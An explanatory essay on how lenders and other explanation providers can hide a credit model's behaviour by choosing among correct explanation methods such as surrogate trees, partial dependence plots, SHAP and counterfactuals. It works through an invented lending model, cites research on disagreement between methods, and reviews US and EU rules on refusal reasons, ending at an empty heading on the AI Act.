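# Whether explanation providers can conceal a model's behaviour by choosing the explanation method

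## Who explains a model, and which methods they can choose from

Banks, insurers, employers and online platforms use machine-learning models to make or prepare decisions about people. Such a model takes in facts about a person, called inputs, and returns an output such as a risk score or a yes or no. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that they combine dozens or hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading them. Explainable AI is the branch of research that develops methods for describing what such models do. These methods often give different accounts of the same model, and the organisation that owes the explanation can usually choose the method. It might therefore choose one that conceals awkward behaviour, and anyone checking the explanation would need a way to detect this.

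### One refused loan

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. Bob uses a model to decide on loans from an applicant's income, gender and years worked. The model turns Alice down, and she asks why. Bob generates several explanations and sends her one, which is true: she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. The model would also have accepted her first application if she had been a man, but Bob withheld that explanation.

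Bob is the explanation provider, who produces the explanation and gives it to Alice, the explanation recipient. The recipient can also be an authority or the general public. The story has no examiner, meaning anyone who checks explanations on behalf of people like Alice, such as an auditor, regulator, court's expert or researcher. Alice sees one explanation of one decision, while Bob can see the model, the other applicants and every explanation he decided not to send. A large part of the problem is how much of what Bob can see is also available to an examiner.

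Bob may not have built his model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that a third of all AI uses were third-party products, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a newer survey, which found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms. A bank that uses a third-party product may have to explain a model that it cannot alter and does not fully understand, but it can still choose how to explain it.

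The methods discussed here are all post-hoc, meaning they are separate from the model and explain it after it has been trained. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) see no comparable manipulation problem with such models for now. Post-hoc explanations can be global, describing how the model behaves over all cases, or local, explaining one decision about one case.

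Confusing the two can lead to fines. In 2023 a Berlin bank's system refused a credit card to a man with a high regular income and a good credit rating. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and left out his own case, so he could not tell what had counted against him, according to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*. The Berlin data protection authority fined the bank 300,000 euros, according to *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a notice from Moldova's National Centre for Personal Data Protection. A financial company in Hamburg was later fined 492,000 euros. Its system had refused cards to several customers with good credit, and the company then answered their requests for reasons inadequately, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the city data protection authority's review of the year.

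Both companies explained too little. Bob's letter is harder to fault, since it is specific to Alice and everything in it is true.

### Four families of method

A surrogate model is a simple stand-in for a complex one. The provider runs many cases through the complex model, records the outputs, and trains a readable model, often a small decision tree, to give the same outputs from the same inputs. People then read the tree to see which simple rules come close to reproducing the complex model's decisions. Closeness is usually measured by fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models give the same output. At 95% fidelity, the tree's output differs from the complex model's in one case in twenty, and the fidelity figure alone doesn't show whose cases those are.

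A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one input changes. To draw the curve for income, the provider takes a set of applicants, sets everyone's income to €20,000 while leaving the rest of their data alone, runs them all through the model and averages the outputs. That gives one point on the curve, and repeating the procedure at €25,000 gives the next. Because each point is an average, rising scores for some applicants can cancel out falling scores for others.

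A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it pushed one particular output up or down. In a letter to an applicant, this might read "your low income counted heavily against you". SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) compares the applicant with a set of other cases, called the reference data, and uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference in output among the inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many altered versions of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results near the applicant's case.

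A counterfactual explanation states changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Both explanations in Alice's case are counterfactual. The method searches for a case close to the applicant's that gets the other decision, and reports how the two differ. The applicant learns what would have been enough, which is useful for reapplying, but learns nothing about the inputs that the explanation doesn't change.

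Surrogate models and partial dependence plots are global, while the attributions and counterfactuals described here are local. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method, and more than half used three or more. The most popular were general rankings of inputs by importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). The survey counted methods per firm, so it doesn't show how many firms have several explanations for the same decision.

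### Why there is no single correct explanation

An obvious remedy would be to demand the correct explanation. For a complex model there generally isn't one, and the trouble starts well before the model gets complex. Take a model that approves anyone who has a high income or a long employment record, and an applicant who has neither. A higher income would have changed the refusal, and so would a longer record, so two counterfactual explanations are true. Attribution fares no better:

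- Compared with an approved applicant who has a high income and an equally short record, the whole difference comes from income.
- Compared with one who has the same low income and a long record, all of it comes from the record.
- Compared with one who has both advantages, SHAP's formula splits it half and half.

One sentence describes this model completely, and the question of how much income mattered still has three defensible answers.

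Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated black-box model usually has no "true internal reason" for a decision, even for an expert who can examine its internals, and that every explanation method has to add its own assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the conflicts between attribution methods to such assumptions. For instance, a model usually cannot run with the income field empty, so a method that measures income's contribution must define what the absence of income means. It may also have to specify which case to compare with, or which altered cases count as nearby. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which of two attributions is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an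 attribution to have.

The disagreements are large in practice. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same person and data, using the same model with twelve inputs. One version of SHAP gave a large weight to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest weight to the ninth. In a German credit dataset with twenty inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. Goethals and colleagues show the outputs of ten counterfactual algorithms for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Of the other nine, one changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only the bank account, and a third changed all fourteen inputs. A provider could have brought any input into the explanation by switching algorithms.

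Someone who knows the methods might object that comparing them is unfair because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this and reply that it is exactly their point. Still, an examiner can learn from the objection that two conflicting explanations are not in themselves evidence of wrongdoing.

Some explanations can be rejected even though there is no single right one. Researchers can test whether a counterfactual explanation is true of a model by running the altered case through it. They can also rule out methods whose results barely change when the model changes. This still leaves many acceptable explanations, and somebody has to choose among them.

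### Who gains from the choice

Whether the freedom to choose an explanation method is a problem depends on who chooses and what they want. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone involved has the same goal, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting, and they can investigate why two methods disagree. *XALIGN* (2026), which proposes a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats such disagreement as a source of insight into the model. A refused loan is the standard adversarial case. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that gives little to contest. Bordt and colleagues add that people build trust in an expert over repeated exchanges, in which a misleading answer eventually has bad consequences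 for the expert, but an applicant who asks only once puts no such pressure on the bank.

Cooperative and adversarial settings do not divide neatly by sector. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", whereas Goethals and colleagues imagine a clinic that favours explanations pointing to expensive treatments and an insurer that favours those pointing to cheap ones. The same bank can be in a cooperative setting when its own staff test the model and in an adversarial one when it explains a decision to an applicant. Goethals and colleagues note that an applicant can benefit from receiving several explanations. The danger arises when the provider sees many explanations and gives the applicant only one.

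Goethals and colleagues group a provider's possible motives for choosing between explanations under liability, beliefs and profit. To avoid liability, a provider might engage in fairwashing, which means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair, or might shift blame, as when a manufacturer of self-driving cars attributes an accident to human error. To promote its beliefs, it might publicise only those explanations of an immigration model that support stricter language requirements, or give unwanted applicants explanations they cannot act on. For profit, it might choose an explanation that helps sell a product, such as telling a rejected job applicant that knowing Python would have helped and showing an advertisement for a Python course alongside. These are scenarios, not recorded cases, and Goethals and colleagues accept that some providers would choose explanations for benevolent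 reasons, for example to avoid reinforcing a stereotype.

Much of the selection also comes from ordinary habit. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study in which 84% of practitioners had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction, with no standard way to resolve them. Goethals and colleagues report from earlier research that most developers fall back on arbitrary rules of thumb such as personal preference. Since choosing a method is normal, an examiner would need more than evidence of a choice to show concealment.

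### Three ways of choosing

The choices that concern Goethals and colleagues come after training and leave the model and its data untouched. They list three.

If a surrogate model shows a pattern that the provider would rather not discuss, and the pattern does not stand out in partial dependence plots, the provider can supply the plots instead. Such a switch is easier to notice in explanations to individuals, because a list of scores looks very different from a sentence about what would have changed the decision.

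A provider can also keep the method and change its settings. LIME's results depend on how many altered cases it generates and how wide a neighbourhood it uses. SHAP has several versions, which give significantly different results. A surrogate can be a linear formula, a shallow tree or a deep one. Counterfactual methods need a definition of "close", and some accept a list of the inputs that an explanation may mention. Such a list has a legitimate use, because it can exclude inputs that people cannot change, such as age. But if the list omits gender, no explanation will mention gender, and an examiner who sees only the finished explanations cannot tell that the list exists.

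The provider can also rerun the same method with the same settings until it gets a result it likes. LIME draws its altered cases at random, so two runs can give different attributions. Some counterfactual algorithms also give inconsistent results for the same model, applicant and settings, and others return several explanations at once and leave the user to choose one. This seems the hardest of the three to detect from outside, because the provider can describe its method and settings truthfully and omit only the number of attempts.

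### Choosing, fabricating and tampering

In all three, the explanation that reaches the recipient is technically correct. This distinguishes choosing an explanation from fabricating one, where the provider makes up an explanation that is false of the model. If Bob had told Alice that €10,000 would be enough when it would not, anyone able to run her altered application through the model could have caught him. Running the same test on the letter he did send would show that it was correct. Choosing also differs from tampering, where the provider, or whoever controls the model, alters the model or the data so that explanation tools give misleading results even when someone uses them properly.

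Choosing the explanation method is the least demanding way for a provider to conceal a model's behaviour. The provider doesn't have to make a false statement or control the model, so a bank that rents its model from a supplier can do it as well as one that built its own.

A provider can also choose between models, which falls between choosing an explanation method and tampering. Bordt and colleagues trained two different types of model on the same diabetes data. The models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations differed for a person on whom they agreed. A bank that has two equally accurate models and uses the one whose explanations suit it better has falsified nothing, but an examiner who looks only at the explanation method will miss that the bank chose its model for the explanations.

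When several explanations are technically correct, an examiner needs a standard for judging the provider's choice among them. Hinns and colleagues use the provider's own stated criterion, and call it cherry-picking when the provider hands over an explanation that is not the best by that criterion. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes. He broke his own rule by sending one that changes two inputs, when the one about gender changes only one. If he had never stated a preference, Alice's examiner would have had no rule for faulting his choice between two true explanations.

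## One lending model described by four methods

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A bank uses a model to score 400 loan applicants based only on their sex and whether they work full-time or part-time. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5.

| Applicants | Number | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time | 100 | 0.6 | approved |
| Men, part-time | 100 | 0.6 | approved |
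| Women, full-time | 100 | 0.8 | approved |
| Women, part-time | 100 | 0.4 | refused |

The bank refuses half the women and none of the men. Working part-time halves a woman's score and makes no difference to a man's.

Suppose a regulator asks the bank to explain the model, and one of the refused women asks why she didn't get a loan. The bank can give the regulator a surrogate model or a partial dependence plot, and the woman a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation, all computed correctly.

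### What the regulator could receive

For the surrogate model, the bank trains a small decision tree on the 400 decisions. The tree first splits applicants by sex and approves all the men. It then splits the women by contract, approving those who work full-time and refusing those who work part-time. The tree matches every decision, so its fidelity is 100% (a tree with only one split could not express the rule). A regulator with this tree can see that the bank refuses only women who work part-time.

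Even this tree reproduces only the decisions, not the scores, so the regulator would not learn from it that full-time women score higher than men. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.7, it would refuse every man, and nobody could predict that from the tree.

To draw the partial dependence plot for sex, the bank first enters all 400 applicants as men without changing their contracts. Every applicant then scores 0.6, so the average is 0.6. Next, the bank enters everyone as a woman. The 200 full-time workers now score 0.8 and the 200 part-time workers score 0.4, so the average is still 0.6 and the plot is flat.

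Changing an applicant's sex would move every one of the 400 scores by 0.2, half of them up and half down, but a regulator who saw only this plot would believe that the model ignores sex. A separate curve for each applicant would show the changes. Moving from full-time to part-time work lowers women's scores by 0.4 and leaves men's unchanged, but the plot for contract falls from 0.7 to 0.5, which suggests a drop of 0.2 for everybody. A bank that had both the tree and the plots could send only the plots, which is the switch that Goethals and colleagues warn about.

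### What the refused woman could receive

The refused woman scored 0.4, and the average applicant scored 0.6. SHAP divides this difference of −0.2 between her sex and her contract, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game.

The calculation needs to know what the model would return if it had only some of the facts about her. Sarpong and Commey call the rule that supplies these numbers the value function. A common rule is to fill in each missing fact from the reference data and average the resulting scores. With all 400 applicants as reference data, this gives four values:

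- If neither fact is known, the average score is 0.6.
- If only her sex is known, half of the filled-in contracts are full-time (0.8) and half part-time (0.4), so the average is 0.6.
- If only her contract is known, half of the filled-in applicants are men (0.6) and half women (0.4), so the average is 0.5.
- If both are known, the score is her own, 0.4.

An input's contribution is the change in this value when the input becomes known. That change can depend on which inputs were already known, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the inputs could become known, which for two inputs means two orders.

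| Order | Change due to sex | Change due to contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Contract first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |
| Average | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The two attributions add up to −0.2, the whole difference between her score and the average. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness.

The woman would conclude from these numbers that her contract counted against her three times as heavily as her sex. She would at least learn that her sex counted, but she would underestimate its effect. Part of the −0.15 for her contract is also due to her sex, since the model does not penalise men for part-time work. If the bank named only the largest factor in its letter, the letter would not mention sex.

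Two counterfactual explanations change a single input. She would have got the loan if she had been a man (0.6) or if she had worked full-time (0.8). Given the first explanation, she would believe the bank had refused her for being a woman, and would have grounds for a complaint. Given the second, she would believe her contract was the obstacle, and might ask her employer for more hours.

Both beliefs are correct but incomplete. In the earlier story of Bob and Alice, Bob revealed what he was doing by breaking his own rule of preferring fewer changes. That rule can't expose the bank, because each explanation makes one change. The bank also has a legitimate reason to send the explanation about working hours, because the woman can act on it, but a bank that wanted to hide the role of sex would send the same letter.

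### Why the results differ

The model can be written as a short formula. Let s be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let c be +1 for full-time work and −1 for part-time work. Then

score = 0.6 + 0.1 × c + 0.1 × s × c.

Sex appears only in the last term, multiplied by contract. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, name interactions as one of two reasons why methods that measure the influence of inputs disagree. They distinguish three ways of treating an interaction, and the lending model gives a different number for each:

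- The pure effect is the change when an input becomes known on its own. Partial dependence plots show pure effects. For the refused woman's sex, it is 0.
- The partial effect is the Shapley value, which shares each interaction among the inputs involved. For her sex, it is −0.05.
- The full effect is the change when the input becomes known after all the others. For her sex, it is −0.1.

All three are correct answers to the question of how much her sex mattered to her score. Without interactions they would be equal.

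The other reason is that inputs are often related. In the example they are not, since half the men and half the women work part-time. Suppose instead that 160 of the 200 women and 40 of the 200 men worked part-time. When only the applicant's sex is known, the bank would have to decide whether to fill in her contract from all applicants or only from women. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. In the altered example, with the same model, her sex would get −0.02 if the bank filled in missing facts from all applicants and −0.05 if it used only applicants who shared the known fact.

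This account does not apply to surrogate trees or counterfactual explanations, because they describe different things. A surrogate tree gives a rule that reproduces the model's decisions, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have been enough to alter the decision.

Herbinger and colleagues propose dividing the cases into groups within which the methods agree. In the lending model, separating men from women is enough. By all three measures, contract then has no effect among men, and part-time work lowers the score among women by 0.2 from the women's average. They tested the idea on a model of hourly bicycle rentals in which whether a day was a working day mattered only through interactions. Three levels of splitting removed about 96% of the disagreement between pure and full local effects. They say the method works best when effects change abruptly, because gradual changes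 can require too many groups to be readable.

An examiner can learn from disagreement between methods. If a plot shows no effect of sex but an attribution shows some, the reason is probably an interaction or a relation between inputs, and the next step is to look at men and women separately.

### Disagreement in real data

The evidence indicates that explanation methods disagree even more on real models, which have more inputs, so the disagreement is not limited to a two-input model that might have been built to produce it.

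The comparison of four attribution methods by Bordt and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used data from the 1994 US census. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 87% accuracy on the test data. SHAP and the counterfactual method gave very different weights to age and capital gains. Bordt and colleagues chose the person in their illustration from the first six in the test data and published the results for all six, so readers can judge how typical the case is. The refused woman received only two counterfactual explanations, far fewer than the more than 100 for each person in their German credit data.

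Six people are too few to show how often the methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared all 15 pairs of six attribution methods. One of their datasets described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven inputs, with risk ratings from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, the two methods in 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in partly reversed order for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger in the German credit data, which have 20 inputs. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more inputs leave more room for different rankings.

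These results are unlikely to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues ran the methods that rely on random sampling until the output stopped changing much, and they calculated the SHAP values exactly for the COMPAS data. However, some pairs of methods agreed closely throughout, and LIME and SHAP gave very similar rankings on photographs. An examiner therefore needs to know which two methods a provider compared before drawing conclusions from their agreement.

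Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and ranked its 17 inputs with SHAP and with LIME. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The choice of method would therefore change a bank's list of factors more if it reported the top three than if it reported the top ten. The rankings are averages over small samples (100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME), which may explain some of the difference.

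Pratama and Tseng also found interactions between features. Income raised the predicted risk for some applicants and lowered it for others, and the more common direction applied to only 53% of them. They attribute part of this to the size of the loan, since an income that is ample for a small loan may be inadequate for a large one. A general statement that income raises or lowers predicted risk would therefore be wrong for nearly half of these applicants.

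A different problem arose because the applicant's credit grade, from A to G, already reflects past defaults. The model relied on the grade, so SHAP ranked past defaults sixteenth out of 17 inputs. A refusal letter based on these attributions would leave out the defaults. Pratama and Tseng observe that such a letter may describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

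### One method, several answers

A provider can get different answers without changing the method. The calculation for the refused woman was exact because there were only two orders to average and the reference data included everyone. With 16 inputs, calculating the exact Shapley value of each input requires 32,768 combinations of known and unknown inputs, so SHAP software often estimates the value from a sample of combinations and a sample of reference cases.

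Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and the same people, drawing 100 new reference cases each time. In one example from the German credit data, a model refused an applicant with high confidence. One run named the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main factors. Another run, for the same refusal by the same model, named savings, the current account and credit history.

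That example was chosen, but Hwang and colleagues found substantial changes in the top factors across four datasets and several types of model. In the larger datasets, rerunning SHAP generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did, and in the smaller ones it generally changed them less. The usual numerical measure of distance between two explanations often made them look stable when the leading factor had changed. This matters because a refusal letter lists the leading factors, not the numbers.

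### Looking inside the model

If explanations made from outside a model conflict, looking inside it might show which one is right. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure that a neural network carries out internally. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations this approach produces to test whether there is only one.

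They trained a tiny network on XOR, a task in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. As with sex in the lending model, the effect of each input reverses when the other changes. They then searched for every part of the network that could do the task perfectly by itself, and found 85. Each part could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 different ways on average. They also worked in reverse, taking two candidate procedures and looking for places where the network might carry them out. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

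Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different procedures or locate the same procedure in different places. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

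These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large ones may behave differently, though they also found 3,209 valid parts in the last layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They leave open whether an explanation's uniqueness matters, since several may predict the network's behaviour equally well. It matters less to an examiner than it might seem, because the lending model refuses half the women and none of the men however many accounts of its inner workings fit.

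### How practitioners choose

The people who produce explanations know about these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When asked what they counted as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top inputs, 19 mentioned opposite directions of effect, and 18 mentioned a different order of inputs. Nearly all said the numbers were not comparable between methods.

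By these standards, the partial dependence plots and the SHAP values for the lending model would hardly count as disagreeing. Both rank contract first and sex second, and both show part-time work lowering the score. They differ only in their numbers, and the data scientists had learned to disregard differences of that sort. The plots put the effect of her sex at 0 and of her contract at −0.1, relative to the average score, while the SHAP values put them at −0.05 and −0.15. A bank's own staff could compare the two, see nothing wrong and pass on the flat plot for sex in good faith.

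Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants. Participants who saw a conflict had to say which explanation they would rely on, if either. They chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and the least popular method 7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was. Almost as often, they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% of the reasons they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

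Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky. One participant noticed that a method had picked out only sensitive inputs, such as age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. Someone who prefers the explanation that looks sensible may discard such a result without meaning to hide it.

Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them resolved the conflicts with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed a measurement such as fidelity. These numbers are small, but a later survey had similar results. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Between them, they had used 16 attribution techniques. Asked why they chose their method, 18 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 popularity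 and 10 rigorous research (they could give several reasons). Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Only three of the 34 gave compliance with regulations as a goal, so the survey is weak evidence about people who write to refused applicants or answer regulators. These people may choose a method more carefully, but they also have more reason to choose one that favours their employer. Still, a bank that tells an examiner it used SHAP because SHAP is popular and easy to run is giving one of the most common reasons in the field. The examiner can't tell from that answer whether the bank is concealing anything, because a bank that had seen the tree and withheld it could give the same answer.

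## Establishing what choice of method the law leaves to the provider

An examiner starts by finding the rule that applies and checking whether it requires a particular explanation method, because a bank's reasons for using SHAP would hardly matter if the law prescribed the method. The main rules on refused credit in the United States and the European Union do not require a particular method, but the American rule at least gives the examiner something to calculate.

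### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to reasons. Congress amended it in 1976 so that people would learn, for example, that a short residence in the area or a recent change of job had counted against them, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal (section 1002.9(b)(2), reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*). Citing internal standards or a low score isn't enough.

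The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the regulation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* does not require any one method for selecting the reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, both meant for scoring systems that give an applicant points on each factor:

- The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.
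- The lender compares them with the average for all applicants.

Under either method, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. A lender may use any other method with results "substantially similar" to those of either one.

The two comparison groups can produce different reasons. Take an invented scorecard with three factors and a passing score of 75.

| | Income | Account age | Credit use | Total |
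|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Average near the cut-off | 30 | 18 | 28 | 76 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 27 | 26 | 77 |
| Shortfall against those near the cut-off | 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 4 | 12 | 1 | 17 |

The main reason for the refusal is income if the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, but the age of the accounts if it compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The official interpretation describes both methods, and the lender can send whichever reason it prefers.

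Switching the comparison group from all applicants to those near the cut-off changes only the averages, so it adds 6 points to every applicant's income shortfall and takes 9 points off every applicant's account-age shortfall. Income therefore gains 15 points on account age in every letter the lender sends. This applicant's account-age shortfall had been 8 points larger than the income shortfall, so the order flipped. Young people and recent immigrants tend to have newer accounts, and a lender that expected complaints from them could move account age down the list by choosing its comparison group once.

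There are good arguments for both comparison groups. A comparison with people who narrowly passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to reapply, while a comparison with all applicants shows where the applicant is unusual.

The comment also leaves smaller choices open. It doesn't define "slightly above", so the lender decides how wide the group near the cut-off is. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, and the two sets can differ if the applicants have changed. The passage on selecting reasons also doesn't specify how finely to divide the factors. If the scorecard split the 12-point shortfall for account age evenly across four inputs, each would fall short by 3 points, and income would have the largest shortfall, at 4 points, even in the comparison with all applicants.

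The CFPB does not specify how many reasons a lender's letter must give, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The choice of method therefore matters more when a lender has dozens of factors than when it has three and could list them all. With dozens, the lender has to leave most of them out, and the method determines which ones the applicant is told about.

### What the American rule excludes

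The same interpretation limits the lender's choice. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then turns it down, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment.

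However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. This is a large concession when the factors in a model interact. In the lending model of the previous section, the refused woman could read "type of employment contract" and never find out that the same contract did not count against men.

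The requirement of substantially similar results somewhat limits which counterfactual explanations a lender can give. Suppose the scorecard gives up to 40 points for each factor, and the applicant needs 15 more points to pass. The applicant could get them from income, account age or credit use, so all three counterfactual explanations are true. But a lender that named only credit use would be giving a factor that ranks last in one accepted comparison and ties for last in the other. An examiner can show this with six subtractions. Unlike Bob's rule about fewer changes, this standard comes from the official interpretation, so the lender cannot avoid it by saying nothing.

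The standard is much weaker for a black box. A neural network doesn't assign points for income or account age, so there are no per-factor averages for an applicant to fall below. The lender first has to compute a score for each factor with a feature attribution method, and the method's reference data then becomes the comparison group. The examiner can still check whether the lender's reasons resemble those of an accepted method, but has to choose an attribution method to do so, and the lender can dispute that choice. The comment also doesn't specify whether "substantially similar" means the same leading reason, the same set of reasons or the same order, or whether the similarity must hold for every applicant or only most.

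When a lender uses a credit score in refusing an applicant, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. The CFPB does not accept this list of factors as a substitute for the lender's own list of reasons for the refusal. The two lists can differ without any deception, because one explains the score and the other explains the lender's decision.

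### What has changed since 2025

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with the reasons lenders must give applicants when they rely on complex algorithms. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the circular said that using artificial intelligence or machine learning did not release a lender from its duty to applicants. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with a later one on the proper use of its sample refusal forms (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). It described the withdrawals as not necessarily final but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*).

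The duty that the circulars interpreted comes from the Act and Regulation B and still stands, as do the official comments on accurate reasons and on methods. An examiner should therefore not read too much into the circulars' withdrawal, which only removes a convenient document to cite against a lender that claims its model is too complicated to explain.

A change to Regulation B itself may matter more. A rule of April 2026, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed the "effects test", which allowed a practice to count as discrimination because of its results, without proof of intent. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. None of its three main changes concerns the reasons for a refusal. But an examiner who finds that a model refuses far more women than men, on inputs that look neutral, can no longer base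 a Regulation B case on those figures alone. Evidence of what the lender knew and intended becomes more important, and this could include evidence that the lender had an explanation showing the pattern but handed over a different one.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as stand-ins for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving federal bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

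### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent of the two comparison groups. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, as well as the significance and expected consequences of those decisions. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets* explains that this right is linked to Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Neither Article 15(1)(h) nor Article 22 specifies an explanation method.

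The leading case is C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness automatically, had produced a poor assessment. When the customer wanted to know how it had reached that assessment, the company gave limited explanations and invoked trade secrets. The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert, and Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* describes the expert's view of what the company had to disclose. The Vienna court then put its questions to the CJEU.

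According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's summary of the ruling, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not use it.

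The CJEU also suggested that, in a case of this kind, it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and Bob's letter to Alice takes this form. The letter may still not satisfy the court. Alice could understand from it how to get a loan, but she could not challenge the role of her gender, because she would not know that it had one. The better reading is probably that a list of changes fails the second half of the test if it leaves out the most contestable one. Bob's lawyers would reply that the court's example does not require every input to be varied, and that Alice's explanation was accurate.

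A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can no longer refuse to give the explanation on that ground alone. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), the company must give the protected information to the competent court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. This is more useful to an examiner working for such a body than anything in the American comment, because a provider that keeps its model from the applicant may still have to show it to someone who can run a second explanation method.

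### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

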